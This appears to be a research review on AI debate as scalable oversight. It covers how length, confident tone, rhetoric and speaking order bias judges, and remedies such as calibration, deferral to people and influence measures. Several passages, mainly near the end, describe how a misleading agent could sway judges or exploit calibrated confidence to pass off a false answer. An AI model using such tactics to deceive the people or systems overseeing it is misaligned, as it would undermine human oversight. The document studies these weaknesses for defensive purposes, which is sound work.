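*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) outlines how a company might argue that an AI agent working on its research would not sabotage that research. The argument depends on four claims, one of which is that an agent that performs well in debate is mostly honest. If judges reward length or assertive tone, an agent could perform well without being honest.

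### Debates with equal limits

In Irving and colleagues' own experiment, both debaters could say the same amount, and neither could use a confident tone. Two programs each claimed that a handwritten digit was a different number, and they took turns revealing pixels to a judge that could not see the rest of the image. From six random pixels, the judge identified 59.4% of digits. When the debaters chose three pixels each, the honest one won 88.9% of the time.

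Later researchers moved to written arguments. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, by Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single expert argues for one answer, which is correct half the time. Judges were more accurate with debate and needed less information. The comparison of human and AI debaters also suggested that more skilled debaters make debate more accurate and consultancy less accurate.

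*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, by Khan, Hughes and colleagues, tested this with models as the experts. The questions were about science-fiction stories that only the debaters, not the judges, could read. Debaters could quote from the story, and a program marked each quotation that matched the text.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
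| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Each debate had three rounds, with at most 150 words per argument. Consultants had up to 300 words per argument, so both procedures produced at most 900 words. The researchers set these limits partly because their model judges preferred longer arguments.

To make debaters more persuasive, Khan and colleagues had each one write several drafts of an argument, often 16, and used the draft that another model rated most convincing. Like the judge, that model had no access to the story. Selection helped debaters on both sides, but it helped those with the right answer more, so the judge's accuracy rose. In consultancy, selection gave more help to consultants arguing for wrong answers, and accuracy fell.

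Quotations probably explain much of the benefit in debate. A debater with the right answer usually has better passages to quote, and stronger debaters used more genuine quotations. Model judges became more accurate when debaters could only quote, and less accurate when debaters had to argue without quotations, which made it easier to lie.

The word limit also matters to this result. Without one, a model biased toward long arguments will select long drafts, whichever side they support. Khan and colleagues aimed for arguments of 70 to 150 words and rejected or shortened the others, so debaters had to become more persuasive mainly by means other than length. The study is good evidence that persuasiveness can favor the truth when both sides have the same limit, but it does not show what happens when one side writes three times as much as the other.

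In one preliminary experiment with human judges, Khan and colleagues compared debates with arguments of 80 to 110 words and debates with arguments of 300 to 350 words. Across all their experiments with GPT-4 models as debaters, people were right in 86% to 92% of debates when they couldn't ask questions, so longer arguments can't have made a large difference to accuracy. But here too, both sides always wrote at the same length.

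### How much of the benefit comes from replies

Debate gives a judge arguments for both sides and each side's replies to the other. Khan and colleagues' results suggest that the arguments helped model judges more than the replies did. Their debaters wrote simultaneously, so they couldn't reply to each other until the second round, yet model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds. With more rounds, GPT-4 Turbo stayed about as accurate and GPT-3.5 Turbo became less so. However, the model that selected drafts rated the wrong side's arguments less convincing as the debate went on, which is one sign that later rounds favored the truth.

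A debater also has to make good use of the chance to reply. Khan and colleagues examined the debates that people judged wrongly. In 26% of them, the debater with the right answer had not responded adequately to the opponent. In 67%, that debater had chosen poor quotations.

Debate helped much less when the judge knew as much as the debaters. When GPT-4 judged debates between copies of itself, it was less accurate than a single model on nine of ten sets of general questions. The exception was a set about common misconceptions. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) extended the comparison to mathematics, coding, logic and questions with images. Debate generally beat consultancy, especially when the debaters had information the judge lacked, but it beat letting the judge answer alone only on some tasks.

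More recently, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on real controversies in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* and found that it beat consultancy for every type of judge they tried. After debates on claims about COVID-19, people were right 70.1% of the time and GPT-4o 69.8%. Model judges instructed to take on the outlook of particular people did better than either. These comparisons show that hearing both sides helps, but they do not measure how much one side gains by saying more or sounding surer.

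It is also uncertain whether greater persuasive skill will keep favoring the truth. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that arguing for a true claim gave language models less of an advantage than it gave people, possibly because the models were more persuasive overall. If so, the advantage of being right could shrink as models improve, contrary to the trend Khan and colleagues found under equal limits with verified quotations.

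### Giving one side better rhetoric

Liu and colleagues directly tested whether rhetoric can win a debate when both sides have a turn to reply. They took four short detective stories with known solutions and had language models argue over two suspects, the culprit and an innocent rival. Each debate had six turns. Both sides described the case, then made an accusation, then gave a rebuttal. The researchers then rewrote one side's accusation and rebuttal in one of four ways:

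- **Anchoring:** the debater keeps returning to one early fact and asks whether the other evidence outweighs it.
- **Fallacies:** the debater relies on a faulty form of reasoning, such as treating two explanations as the only possible ones.
- **Jargon:** the debater describes ordinary facts in legal or forensic language.
- **Verbosity:** the debater adds a second supporting reason, with the relevant facts and an explanation.

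Each story had one unaltered debate and 16 altered ones, because the researchers wrote two versions of each kind of rhetoric for each side. There were 68 debates in all. Four hundred people each judged one debate without seeing the original story, and earned a small bonus if they identified the culprit. The researchers excluded 31 people, nearly all for reading too fast, which left 369.

The table gives the shift toward the manipulated side:

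| Rhetoric | Shift in points | 95% interval | p | p, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four together | 8.6 | 2.9 to 14.2 | .002 | – |
| Verbosity | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 | .052 | .209 |
| Anchoring | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 | .105 | .315 |
| Jargon | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 | .201 | .401 |
| Fallacies | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 | .201 | .401 |

Together, the four kinds of rhetoric clearly moved verdicts. Verbosity had the largest estimated effect, but it may have had none. Only 72 people judged the verbose debates, and the interval runs from slightly below zero to 22 points after correcting for the greater chance of a false positive across four tests. The four effects also did not differ detectably from one another (p = .956), so the study gives no reason to think that verbosity is worse than jargon.

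### Why the verbosity result is hard to interpret

The extra reasons lengthened the verbose side's accusation from three sentences to five and its rebuttal from five to seven. A judge who gave those reasons some weight was not necessarily making a mistake.

For example, in a story about a stolen necklace, the verbose side accused an innocent colonel, and one participant found it more persuasive because it mentioned his baggy suit with large pockets. The pockets were part of the second reason the researchers had prepared against the colonel, so the participant seems to have responded to the added reason rather than the number of words. The reason was a bad one, since the hostess had hung up the colonel's coat when he arrived.

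Selection is another problem. Before showing any debate to people, Liu and colleagues had six language models judge it. They kept an altered debate only if at least one model moved toward the manipulated side, compared with its verdict on the unaltered debate, and no model moved away. Otherwise they wrote a new version. The final debates therefore contain rhetoric already known to work on at least one model, and ordinary rhetoric might have less effect. The models' published verdicts on the verbose debates imply a shift of 26 points, but the filter guaranteed that this figure would be positive. The figure for people is more informative because the researchers did not select debates by how people judged them. It still describes the effect of successful examples, which an attacker might choose, rather than that of a typical long argument.

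The most important limit for judging whether replies work is that the researchers rewrote one side's turns but left the other side's unchanged. The opponent therefore wrote the rebuttal without seeing the jargon, the fallacy or the added reason. A debater who could read the altered argument might have translated the jargon, named the fallacy or shown why the extra reason was weak. The shift of 8.6 points shows that rhetoric can sway people in a debate with rebuttals, but not how much of the shift would remain after a rebuttal aimed at the rhetoric itself.

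Even without added rhetoric, the debates also did little to reveal the truth. People were right in about 51% of unaltered debates and 52% of all debates (calculated from the published figures), when guessing would give 50%. Khan and colleagues' human judges were right 88% of the time, but they had passed a selection process, had judged many debates and could rely on verified quotations. Liu and colleagues' participants each judged only one debate, between debaters who followed a fixed plan. The truth had no strong advantage in this study for rhetoric to overcome.

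### Speaking first

Order had a larger effect than rhetoric. People were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In the unaltered debates, the figures were 75% and 32%.

In theory, going second should help, because the second debater can respond to everything the first has said. It helped slightly in Irving and colleagues' pixel game, where the honest side won 90.4% of six-pixel games when it moved second and 87.4% when it moved first. Khan and colleagues found that order made little difference to people, but their debaters wrote at the same time, so "first" only meant that an argument appeared higher on the page.

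Liu and colleagues say they balanced speaking order, but they did so across only four stories. The truthful side spoke first in every version of two stories and second in every version of the other two. The gap of about 22 points could therefore reflect differences between the stories. Among people who explained their verdicts, accuracy ranged from 72% for a story about a missing quarterback to 29% for one about a missing briefcase.

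The two mysteries in which the truthful side spoke first do not look easier than the other two. On the website where readers vote on the full stories, 82% and 58% of votes on the culprit were "guilty" in those two, compared with 66% and 88% in the others. The six model judges were also less accurate on the unaltered debates about those two, with 5 correct verdicts out of 12, compared with 8 out of 12 for the others. Both comparisons make a real order effect more plausible, but a debate presents only some of a story's clues, and one debate with weak clues could account for much of the gap. Running each debate again with the speakers swapped would show whether speaking order has an effect.

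Order also complicates the result on rhetoric:

| Manipulated side | People who chose the first speaker |
|---|---|
| Neither | 70.8% |
| First speaker | 66.9% |
| Second speaker | 49.7% |

The overall shift is half the difference between the last two rows. Compared with the unaltered debates, however, rhetoric did not help first speakers but raised second speakers' share from 29.2% to 50.3%. Nobody could answer the second speaker's rebuttal because the second speaker spoke last. This is consistent with the idea that replies limit the effect of rhetoric, but the comparison relies on four unaltered debates and 72 judges, and the replies in this study did not address the rhetoric.

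### Noticing the rhetoric

A judge who recognizes a rhetorical trick might discount it without help from the opponent. After giving their verdicts, participants said whether they had noticed biased arguing and which side had done more of it. The 88 people who correctly identified the manipulated side had chosen it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else who judged an altered debate (p = .014).

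This may mean that noticing the rhetoric protected people from it. But participants were asked about bias after giving their verdict, and people who have just rejected a side may be quicker to call it biased. They were also not very good at telling altered debates from unaltered ones, reporting bias in 55% of the former and 49% of the latter. Verbosity was the easiest kind to recognize, yet only 15 of the 72 people who judged verbose debates identified both the side and the type.

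Noticing the manipulation didn't help people find the culprit either. Those who identified the manipulated side were right 52% of the time, compared with 51% for the others. The manipulated side was right in half of the debates, so discounting it would cause about as many errors as it prevented.

People's confidence did not indicate which verdicts to trust. Participants who rated their confidence at 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time. Khan and colleagues' judges were much better calibrated. Keeping only verdicts given with at least 75% confidence retained 65% of the questions and raised accuracy to 94%.

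People who based their verdict on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. This is only weak evidence that judges should concentrate on what they can check, because nearly all of these people judged one of two stories, and the advantage appeared in only one of them. In that story, marks from high heels pointed to the culprit, so citing them was almost the same as accusing her. Across all the altered debates, people who cited physical evidence still sided with the manipulated debater 69% of the time.

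### What a reply can correct

A reply helps most when the opponent can show that a claim is false or overstated. In the CRAwDAD debates, for example, peers corrected very confident first speakers. Those agents could concede without losing anything, whereas a debater rewarded for winning has a reason to keep defending a false claim. The judge then needs a way to check who is right. Judges in Khan and colleagues' debates could use verified quotations for this, but some model judges believed unverified ones even after the researchers had told them not to.

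An opponent has less to rebut when the extra words are true but irrelevant, or when a debater sounds more certain about a claim that neither side can prove. The opponent can tell the judge to ignore the padding or the tone, but these experiments did not test whether judges would do so. Researchers could use Liu and colleagues' debates to test this by showing some judges the original rebuttal and others a rebuttal written in response to the altered argument, with the same word limit. The difference between the shifts in the two groups would be the part of the advantage that a reply removes.

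## Which rules of deliberation reduce the advantage, and at what cost

When a reply can't undo the effect of padding or an assertive tone, developers can change the rules so that length and confidence are less likely to affect the decision. Most of these rules also discard some useful information, because length and confidence are sometimes informative.

### Limiting and rewriting arguments

The simplest rule gives both sides the same word limit, as Khan and colleagues did. The debaters in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) also had a word limit, and their instructions banned closing summaries, which removes one common kind of repetition. But arguments can still differ in length, since under a 150-word limit one agent can write 40 words and its opponent all 150. A word limit also does not restrict tone, and the 2026 study's instructions told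 debaters to use persuasive rhetoric.

Length limits put whichever side needs more words at a disadvantage. One sentence is enough to say that Canberra is Australia's capital, but a proof may need a page. Neither study compared limited debates with unlimited ones, so the size of this disadvantage is unknown. Statistical corrections such as AlpacaEval's avoid the problem by letting agents write freely, but they adjust an average over many verdicts and can't settle a single debate.

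A language model can also rewrite the arguments into a common form before the judge reads them. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) takes this furthest, with a rewriter that receives a question, a model's natural response and two candidate answers, and writes two responses that differ only in the answer. This keeps length and tone from favoring either answer, but it also keeps the judge from seeing different reasons for each. The method suits a choice between short answers but would defeat the purpose of a debate.

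A milder version keeps the reasoning and standardizes only its presentation. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) tried this on 72 student maths solutions that a model judge had badly mismarked. After the solutions were rewritten, the judge still made a large error on 64 and gave exactly the right mark to only two. Presentation was evidently not the main problem, but these solutions had not been padded, so the result is only weak evidence about length.

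The rewriter also has its own biases. *CLEAR* (2025), a study of how language models rewrite arguments, points out that a model may treat text of a certain length as good and so change it less. A tendency toward positive wording could turn an argument against a proposal into one for it. A weak rewriter may also cut a reason it doesn't understand, or delete a "probably" that expressed real doubt. Developers could test for some of these problems by padding an argument and checking whether the rewriter returns nearly the same short text for the original and padded versions.

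Changing the judge's instructions is easier. Soumik recommends making the formatting uniform or telling judges to ignore it. Asking judges for step-by-step analysis reduced the preference for formatted text from +0.76 to +0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from +0.68 to +0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4. But the same instruction made the five judges lean further toward padded text on average, so a prompt that reduces one bias can increase another.

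### Showing, hiding and recalibrating confidence

Hiding agents' confidence scores leaves any assertive wording in place. In *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression*, Lin and Hooi (2025) measured what is lost when the scores are hidden. They paired GPT-4o mini with either Llama-3.1-70B or Phi-4. Both agents answered alone and then took turns for two more rounds, with or without seeing each other's confidence on a scale from 0 to 100.

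Before the discussions, the researchers fitted a curve to each agent's answers on questions with known answers. The curve converts a raw score s into a calibrated one:

calibrated score = 1 / (1 + e^−(A × s + B))

The constants A and B are chosen so that the converted scores match how often the agent is right. If an agent always reports 95% but is right 60% of the time, recalibration lowers its score to about 60%, below that of an agent that reports 75% and is right that often.

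On all four sets of questions, pairs that shared recalibrated self-reported confidence scores were more accurate than pairs whose confidence was hidden, by 2.9 to 4.8 percentage points. The average gain was 3.6 points, compared with 2.4 without recalibration. Some of the gain came from how the system settled disagreements, since it took the more confident agent's answer when scores were available and picked at random when they were not. But the individual agents also improved. On one set of reasoning tasks, Llama's final accuracy rose from 69.3% to 75.0%.

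Recalibration mattered more in a test where the confidence scores came from the probabilities of the agents' answers. Lin and Hooi looked at exam questions on which GPT-4o mini and Phi-4 disagreed and had different scores. Without recalibration, the agent with the right answer had the higher score 61% of the time before discussion and only 27% after one round. With recalibration, it had the higher score 67% of the time before discussion and 57% after.

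*Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio, 2026) later reported weaker results for Lin and Hooi's method, using small open-weight models on five tasks, including detecting hate speech and identifying a writer's stance. The method scored about 3 to 8 points below the best single agent on four tasks and 4 points above it on exam questions. Ordinary discussion scored within a point of the method on every task, so the confidence scores added almost nothing. The models and most of the tasks differed from Lin and Hooi's, and the agents exchanged arguments only once, which may explain the weaker results.

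### Training agents to state confidence honestly

Zhu and colleagues changed the agents themselves, using reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more of a numerical reward. Leaving out some scaling constants, their reward for each answer was

reward = a × z + b × [z × log w + (1 − z) × log(1 − w)]

Here z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and w is the agent's stated confidence as a number between 0 and 1. The constants a and b set how much accuracy and honest confidence count. The first term rewards a right answer, and the bracketed term is a penalty that grows quickly with confidence in a wrong answer. At 90% confidence, the penalty is 0.11 for a right answer and 2.30 for a wrong one. An agent that is right 70% of the time has an average penalty of 0.76 if it reports 90% confidence and 0.61 if it reports 70%.

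Recalibration corrects a score after the agent has produced it. This training also teaches agents how to use one another's scores, because it rewards the answers they give after reading those scores. The training requires access to the model's weights, whereas recalibration needs only a set of questions with known answers.

The table compares discussion among five trained agents with a majority vote that involved no discussion:

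| Questions | Qwen2.5-7B, vote | Qwen2.5-7B, trained | Llama-3.1-8B, vote | Llama-3.1-8B, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 90.8% | 91.0% | 87.0% | 88.2% |
| Common sense | 80.8% | 81.0% | 71.8% | 73.4% |
| Choosing how a text continues | 76.2% | 78.2% | 68.6% | 68.5% |
| Broad exam | 76.4% | 76.9% | 71.1% | 72.0% |
| Graduate science | 33.5% | 35.0% | 29.0% | 35.2% |
| School science | 88.0% | 91.1% | 83.2% | 88.2% |

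Qwen gained about 1.3 points on average and Llama about 2.5. The gains on the two science sets are more impressive because both sets were outside the training material. But honest confidence was not the only cause, because the agents in the vote had no extra training. Zhu and colleagues also trained agents to combine answers without a reward for confidence. When both kinds of agent started from more varied answers, the confidence reward added 2.0 points on average for Qwen and 0.9 for Llama. On graduate science, Llama reached 35.0% without the reward and 35.2% with it.

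These gains are not directly comparable with Lin and Hooi's, which were measured against a discussion with hidden confidence. Lin and Hooi also used pairs of agents, which have no majority when they disagree.

### When the surest agent is no better than a random one

Some systems use confidence to decide which agent speaks next. In *What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing*, Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) audited this rule with three copies of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on 4,181 olympiad maths problems. Before each turn, every agent privately gave an answer and a confidence score, and the most confident agent then spoke to the group. The agents' confidence averaged 79%, but only 52% of their answers were right.

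Recalibration removed almost all of the calibration error, which fell from 0.278 to 0.008 on questions held out from the fitting. This helps anyone who wants to act only on reliable answers. Before recalibration, 75% of answers had a score of at least 70%, and 59% of those were right. Afterwards, only 14% scored that high, and 91% of those were right.

The ranking did not improve. A right answer had a higher score than a wrong one about 72% of the time, both before and after. When Jiang and colleagues repeated the audit with Google's Gemma 4 31B, the raw figure was 54% on biology and 44% on maths, where 50% is chance. Following the surest agent then did harm:

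| Agents and questions | Surest agent right | Random agent right |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, maths | 49.7% | 49.0% |
| gpt-oss, biology | 53.2% | 56.9% |
| Gemma, biology | 39.9% | 45.5% |
| Gemma, maths | 36.2% | 47.4% |

The random rule chose only among usable answers, which may explain part of the gap. Even a perfect rule would have reached only 54.9% with gpt-oss on maths, because on most of the other turns no agent had the right answer.

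Recalibration helps least when the agents are copies of one model. Applying the same curve to every agent's confidence score cannot move a higher score below a lower one, so the most confident agent stays the most confident or ties. Lin and Hooi fitted separate curves to different models, which can change how the agents rank.

### Combining two agents' confidence

A group's answer also needs its own confidence score. Elahi and colleagues propose a method in which each of two agents keeps its first answer unless the discussion raises its confidence by more than a set threshold. The threshold can allow for the usual rise in confidence during discussion. If the agents then agree, the program multiplies their odds of being right to score the group's answer. If they disagree, it takes the more confident agent's answer and divides the larger odds by the smaller.

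Two agents who are each 80% sure of Canberra have odds of 4 to 1, which multiply to 16 to 1, or 94%. That is too high if they are partly repeating the same evidence, so the program raises the combined odds to a power w:

discounted odds = (combined odds)^w

The best value of w was below 1 in 118 of 120 settings, with a median of 0.65. At w = 0.65, the two agents' joint confidence in Canberra is 86% instead of 94%. The discount roughly halved the calibration error without changing any answers.

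With this method, average accuracy ranged from 0.9 points below the best single agent to 3.4 points above it, while with ordinary discussion it ranged from 8.2 points below to 4.4 above. The method therefore avoids most of the harm from discussion, but it also loses some of the benefit on exam questions, where ordinary discussion did best. It does not protect against a false argument that makes the listener much more confident, because that argument passes the threshold.

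### Independent answers, votes and agreement

If an agent records its answer before discussion, the length and tone of other agents' answers can't influence it. The standard form of peer discussion already includes this step, but in Kaesberg and colleagues' default set-up, one agent wrote a draft and the others responded to it. Having every agent write its own draft first raised accuracy by an average of 3.3 points on yes-or-no questions that need several steps of reasoning.

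A stricter rule let agents see only one another's solutions from the previous turn. This raised accuracy by 7.4 points. When agents shared their reasoning but not their final solutions, accuracy fell by 6.4 points. The stricter rule leaves less text whose length or tone could influence agents, but it also made the answers more varied, which may instead explain the gain. It would be a poor choice for problems like the bat and ball, because it would withhold the short proof that changes people's minds.

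With Llama 3 8B, voting scored 13.2 points higher on average than agreement on three sets of reasoning tasks, but 2.8 points lower on three sets of knowledge questions. The reasoning average depends heavily on murder mysteries, where voting scored 26.4 points higher, compared with 0.2 points higher on the yes-or-no questions.

Neither voting nor requiring agreement targets length or confidence. Kaesberg and colleagues suggest that agents can easily vote for an answer that looks right but contains small errors, and that requiring agreement makes them check answers repeatedly. However, those checks are weaker when agents agree too readily. When agents could vote for as many solutions as they liked, they often approved everything, and 59% of discussions ended without a decision.

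Kaesberg and colleagues also asked agents whether they wanted to challenge a group's final answer. Agents who could read the discussion challenged the answer less often, and the rate fell by 60% on the yes-or-no questions. A reviewer may therefore be more independent if it sees only the answer. But the challenges did not improve accuracy, and on reasoning tasks they made about 3% of the answers worse.

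### Declining to decide

A group can also pass a doubtful question to a person. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Debate to Decision*, do this with conformal prediction, a method that produces a list of plausible answers instead of a single one:

1. Three agents discuss a multiple-choice question, and each gives a probability for every option.
2. The program averages the three probabilities for each option.
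3. Using questions with known answers, it finds a cutoff that the right option's average reaches about 95% of the time.
4. For a new question, it lists every option that reaches the cutoff. If there is only one, the system acts on it. Otherwise, a person decides.

Suppose the cutoff is 10%. Two agents put 90% on Canberra and 5% on Sydney, and a third puts 95% on Sydney and 5% on Canberra. The averages are 62% for Canberra and 35% for Sydney. Both exceed the cutoff, so both go to a person. One falsely confident agent can force a review here, but it can't make the system announce Sydney unless it also persuades the others.

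The agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B. After four rounds on 4,158 exam questions, they agreed unanimously on a wrong answer 586 times. The method flagged 81.9% of these wrong answers, along with 31.9% of the unanimous right answers. People would have to review about 1,100 correct answers to catch 480 wrong ones. On law questions, the method flagged nearly every unanimous answer, right or wrong.

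A much simpler rule, which acts only if the top option averages at least 95%, caught 79.4% of the wrong agreements and flagged 26.8% of the right ones. Conformal prediction adds the list and a guarantee that the list contains the right answer at least 95% of the time on average. The guarantee holds only if new questions resemble those used to set the cutoff and if the number of rounds is fixed in advance. It doesn't mean that 95% of the answers the system acts on are right.

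### Training the listener

Developers can also train agents to respond better to persuasion. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) had two small models argue about trivia questions. The persuader appealed to logic, emotion or its own credibility, and the listener was instructed to be either accepting or resistant. A program scored each reply by whether that reply and the turns that followed from it gave the right answer. The researchers then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring replies, balancing examples of resistance and acceptance.

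They tested Llama-3.1-70B on a set in which half the cases called for keeping a right answer and half for replacing a wrong one:

| Training | Right answer kept | Wrong answer corrected | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| Resistance only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| Acceptance only | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| Both | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

Resistance training made the model almost impossible to correct, and in some training runs the model refused to answer questions at all. Researchers who test only for resistance would miss these problems and see the training as successful. On a separate test, in which an adversary argued for false claims over several rounds, resistance training reduced the rate at which the model adopted them from 60.8% to 15.1%, compared with 22.7% for balanced training.

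Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also examined what made a smaller model with balanced training change its answer. The probabilities it assigned to its own answer and to the proposed one predicted nearly every decision, while the perceived confidence of the messages had no significant effect. A listener that ignores assertive tone should behave this way. However, the researchers didn't run the same analysis on the model as it was before this training, so the training may not be the reason. Such a listener also depends on its prior beliefs, and will reject a correction from Sydney to Canberra if it considers Sydney much more probable.

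### Measuring who has influence

A group at Virginia Tech has developed measures that could warn developers when one agent dominates. Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates*, count how often other agents move toward each agent's previous position, giving more weight to moves that come with good reasoning. They turn the counts into shares of influence and calculate

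influence asymmetry = 1 − entropy of the shares ÷ log(number of agents)

Asymmetry is 0 when three agents have equal shares of influence, 0.42 when their shares are 80%, 10% and 10%, and 1 when one agent has all the influence.

People who compared pairs of debates on politics and city planning preferred the one with more even influence 65% to 76% of the time. The number of tokens predicted their choices no better than chance. On 100 exam questions, the researchers combined evenness of influence and three other measures, such as whether agents respond to one another, into a single score. When the initial majority was wrong, debates with high scores recovered the right answer 74% of the time, compared with 40% for debates with low scores. Those two percentages are rough because there were so few questions.

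More even influence doesn't always improve accuracy, which leveled off or fell at the highest values of several measures. Pitre and colleagues gave agents complementary roles, so each had something to contribute, and they accept that unequal influence can be desirable when one agent knows the answer. Their measure can show that an agent is dominating, but not whether its dominance is justified.

### Tests with agents that try to mislead

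Researchers have tested most of these remedies only for accuracy, with agents that were trying to answer correctly. This applies to recalibrated scores, training for honest confidence, combining two agents' confidence, voting rules and conformal prediction. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues tested their listeners against deliberate persuasion, but didn't separate length or tone from content. When Pitre and colleagues told one agent to dominate, their measure of even influence fell by 83%, while their other three measures fell by 26% to 34%. This shows that the measure can detect domination, but not that using it prevents bad decisions. Khan and colleagues limited the number of words in debates where one side argued for a wrong answer, but nobody ran the same debates without the limits to see how much they helped.

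Rules that work with honest agents may not work when an agent tries to mislead the others. Recalibration works only if an agent's confidence scores mean the same thing in use as they did on the calibration questions. An agent that reports its confidence honestly on those questions can later claim 95% confidence in one false answer, and its good record will make the claim more credible. The conformal guarantee has a similar weakness, because a manipulated discussion no longer resembles the ones used to set the cutoff.

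In *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026), a model rewrites wrong answers as statements of absolute certainty, without changing the claim or adding sources. Only the wrong answers are edited, as with the padding in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, so a judge could do well by distrusting every long or confident answer. A harder test would include right answers with the same edits, which would show whether a remedy had removed the bias or reversed it.
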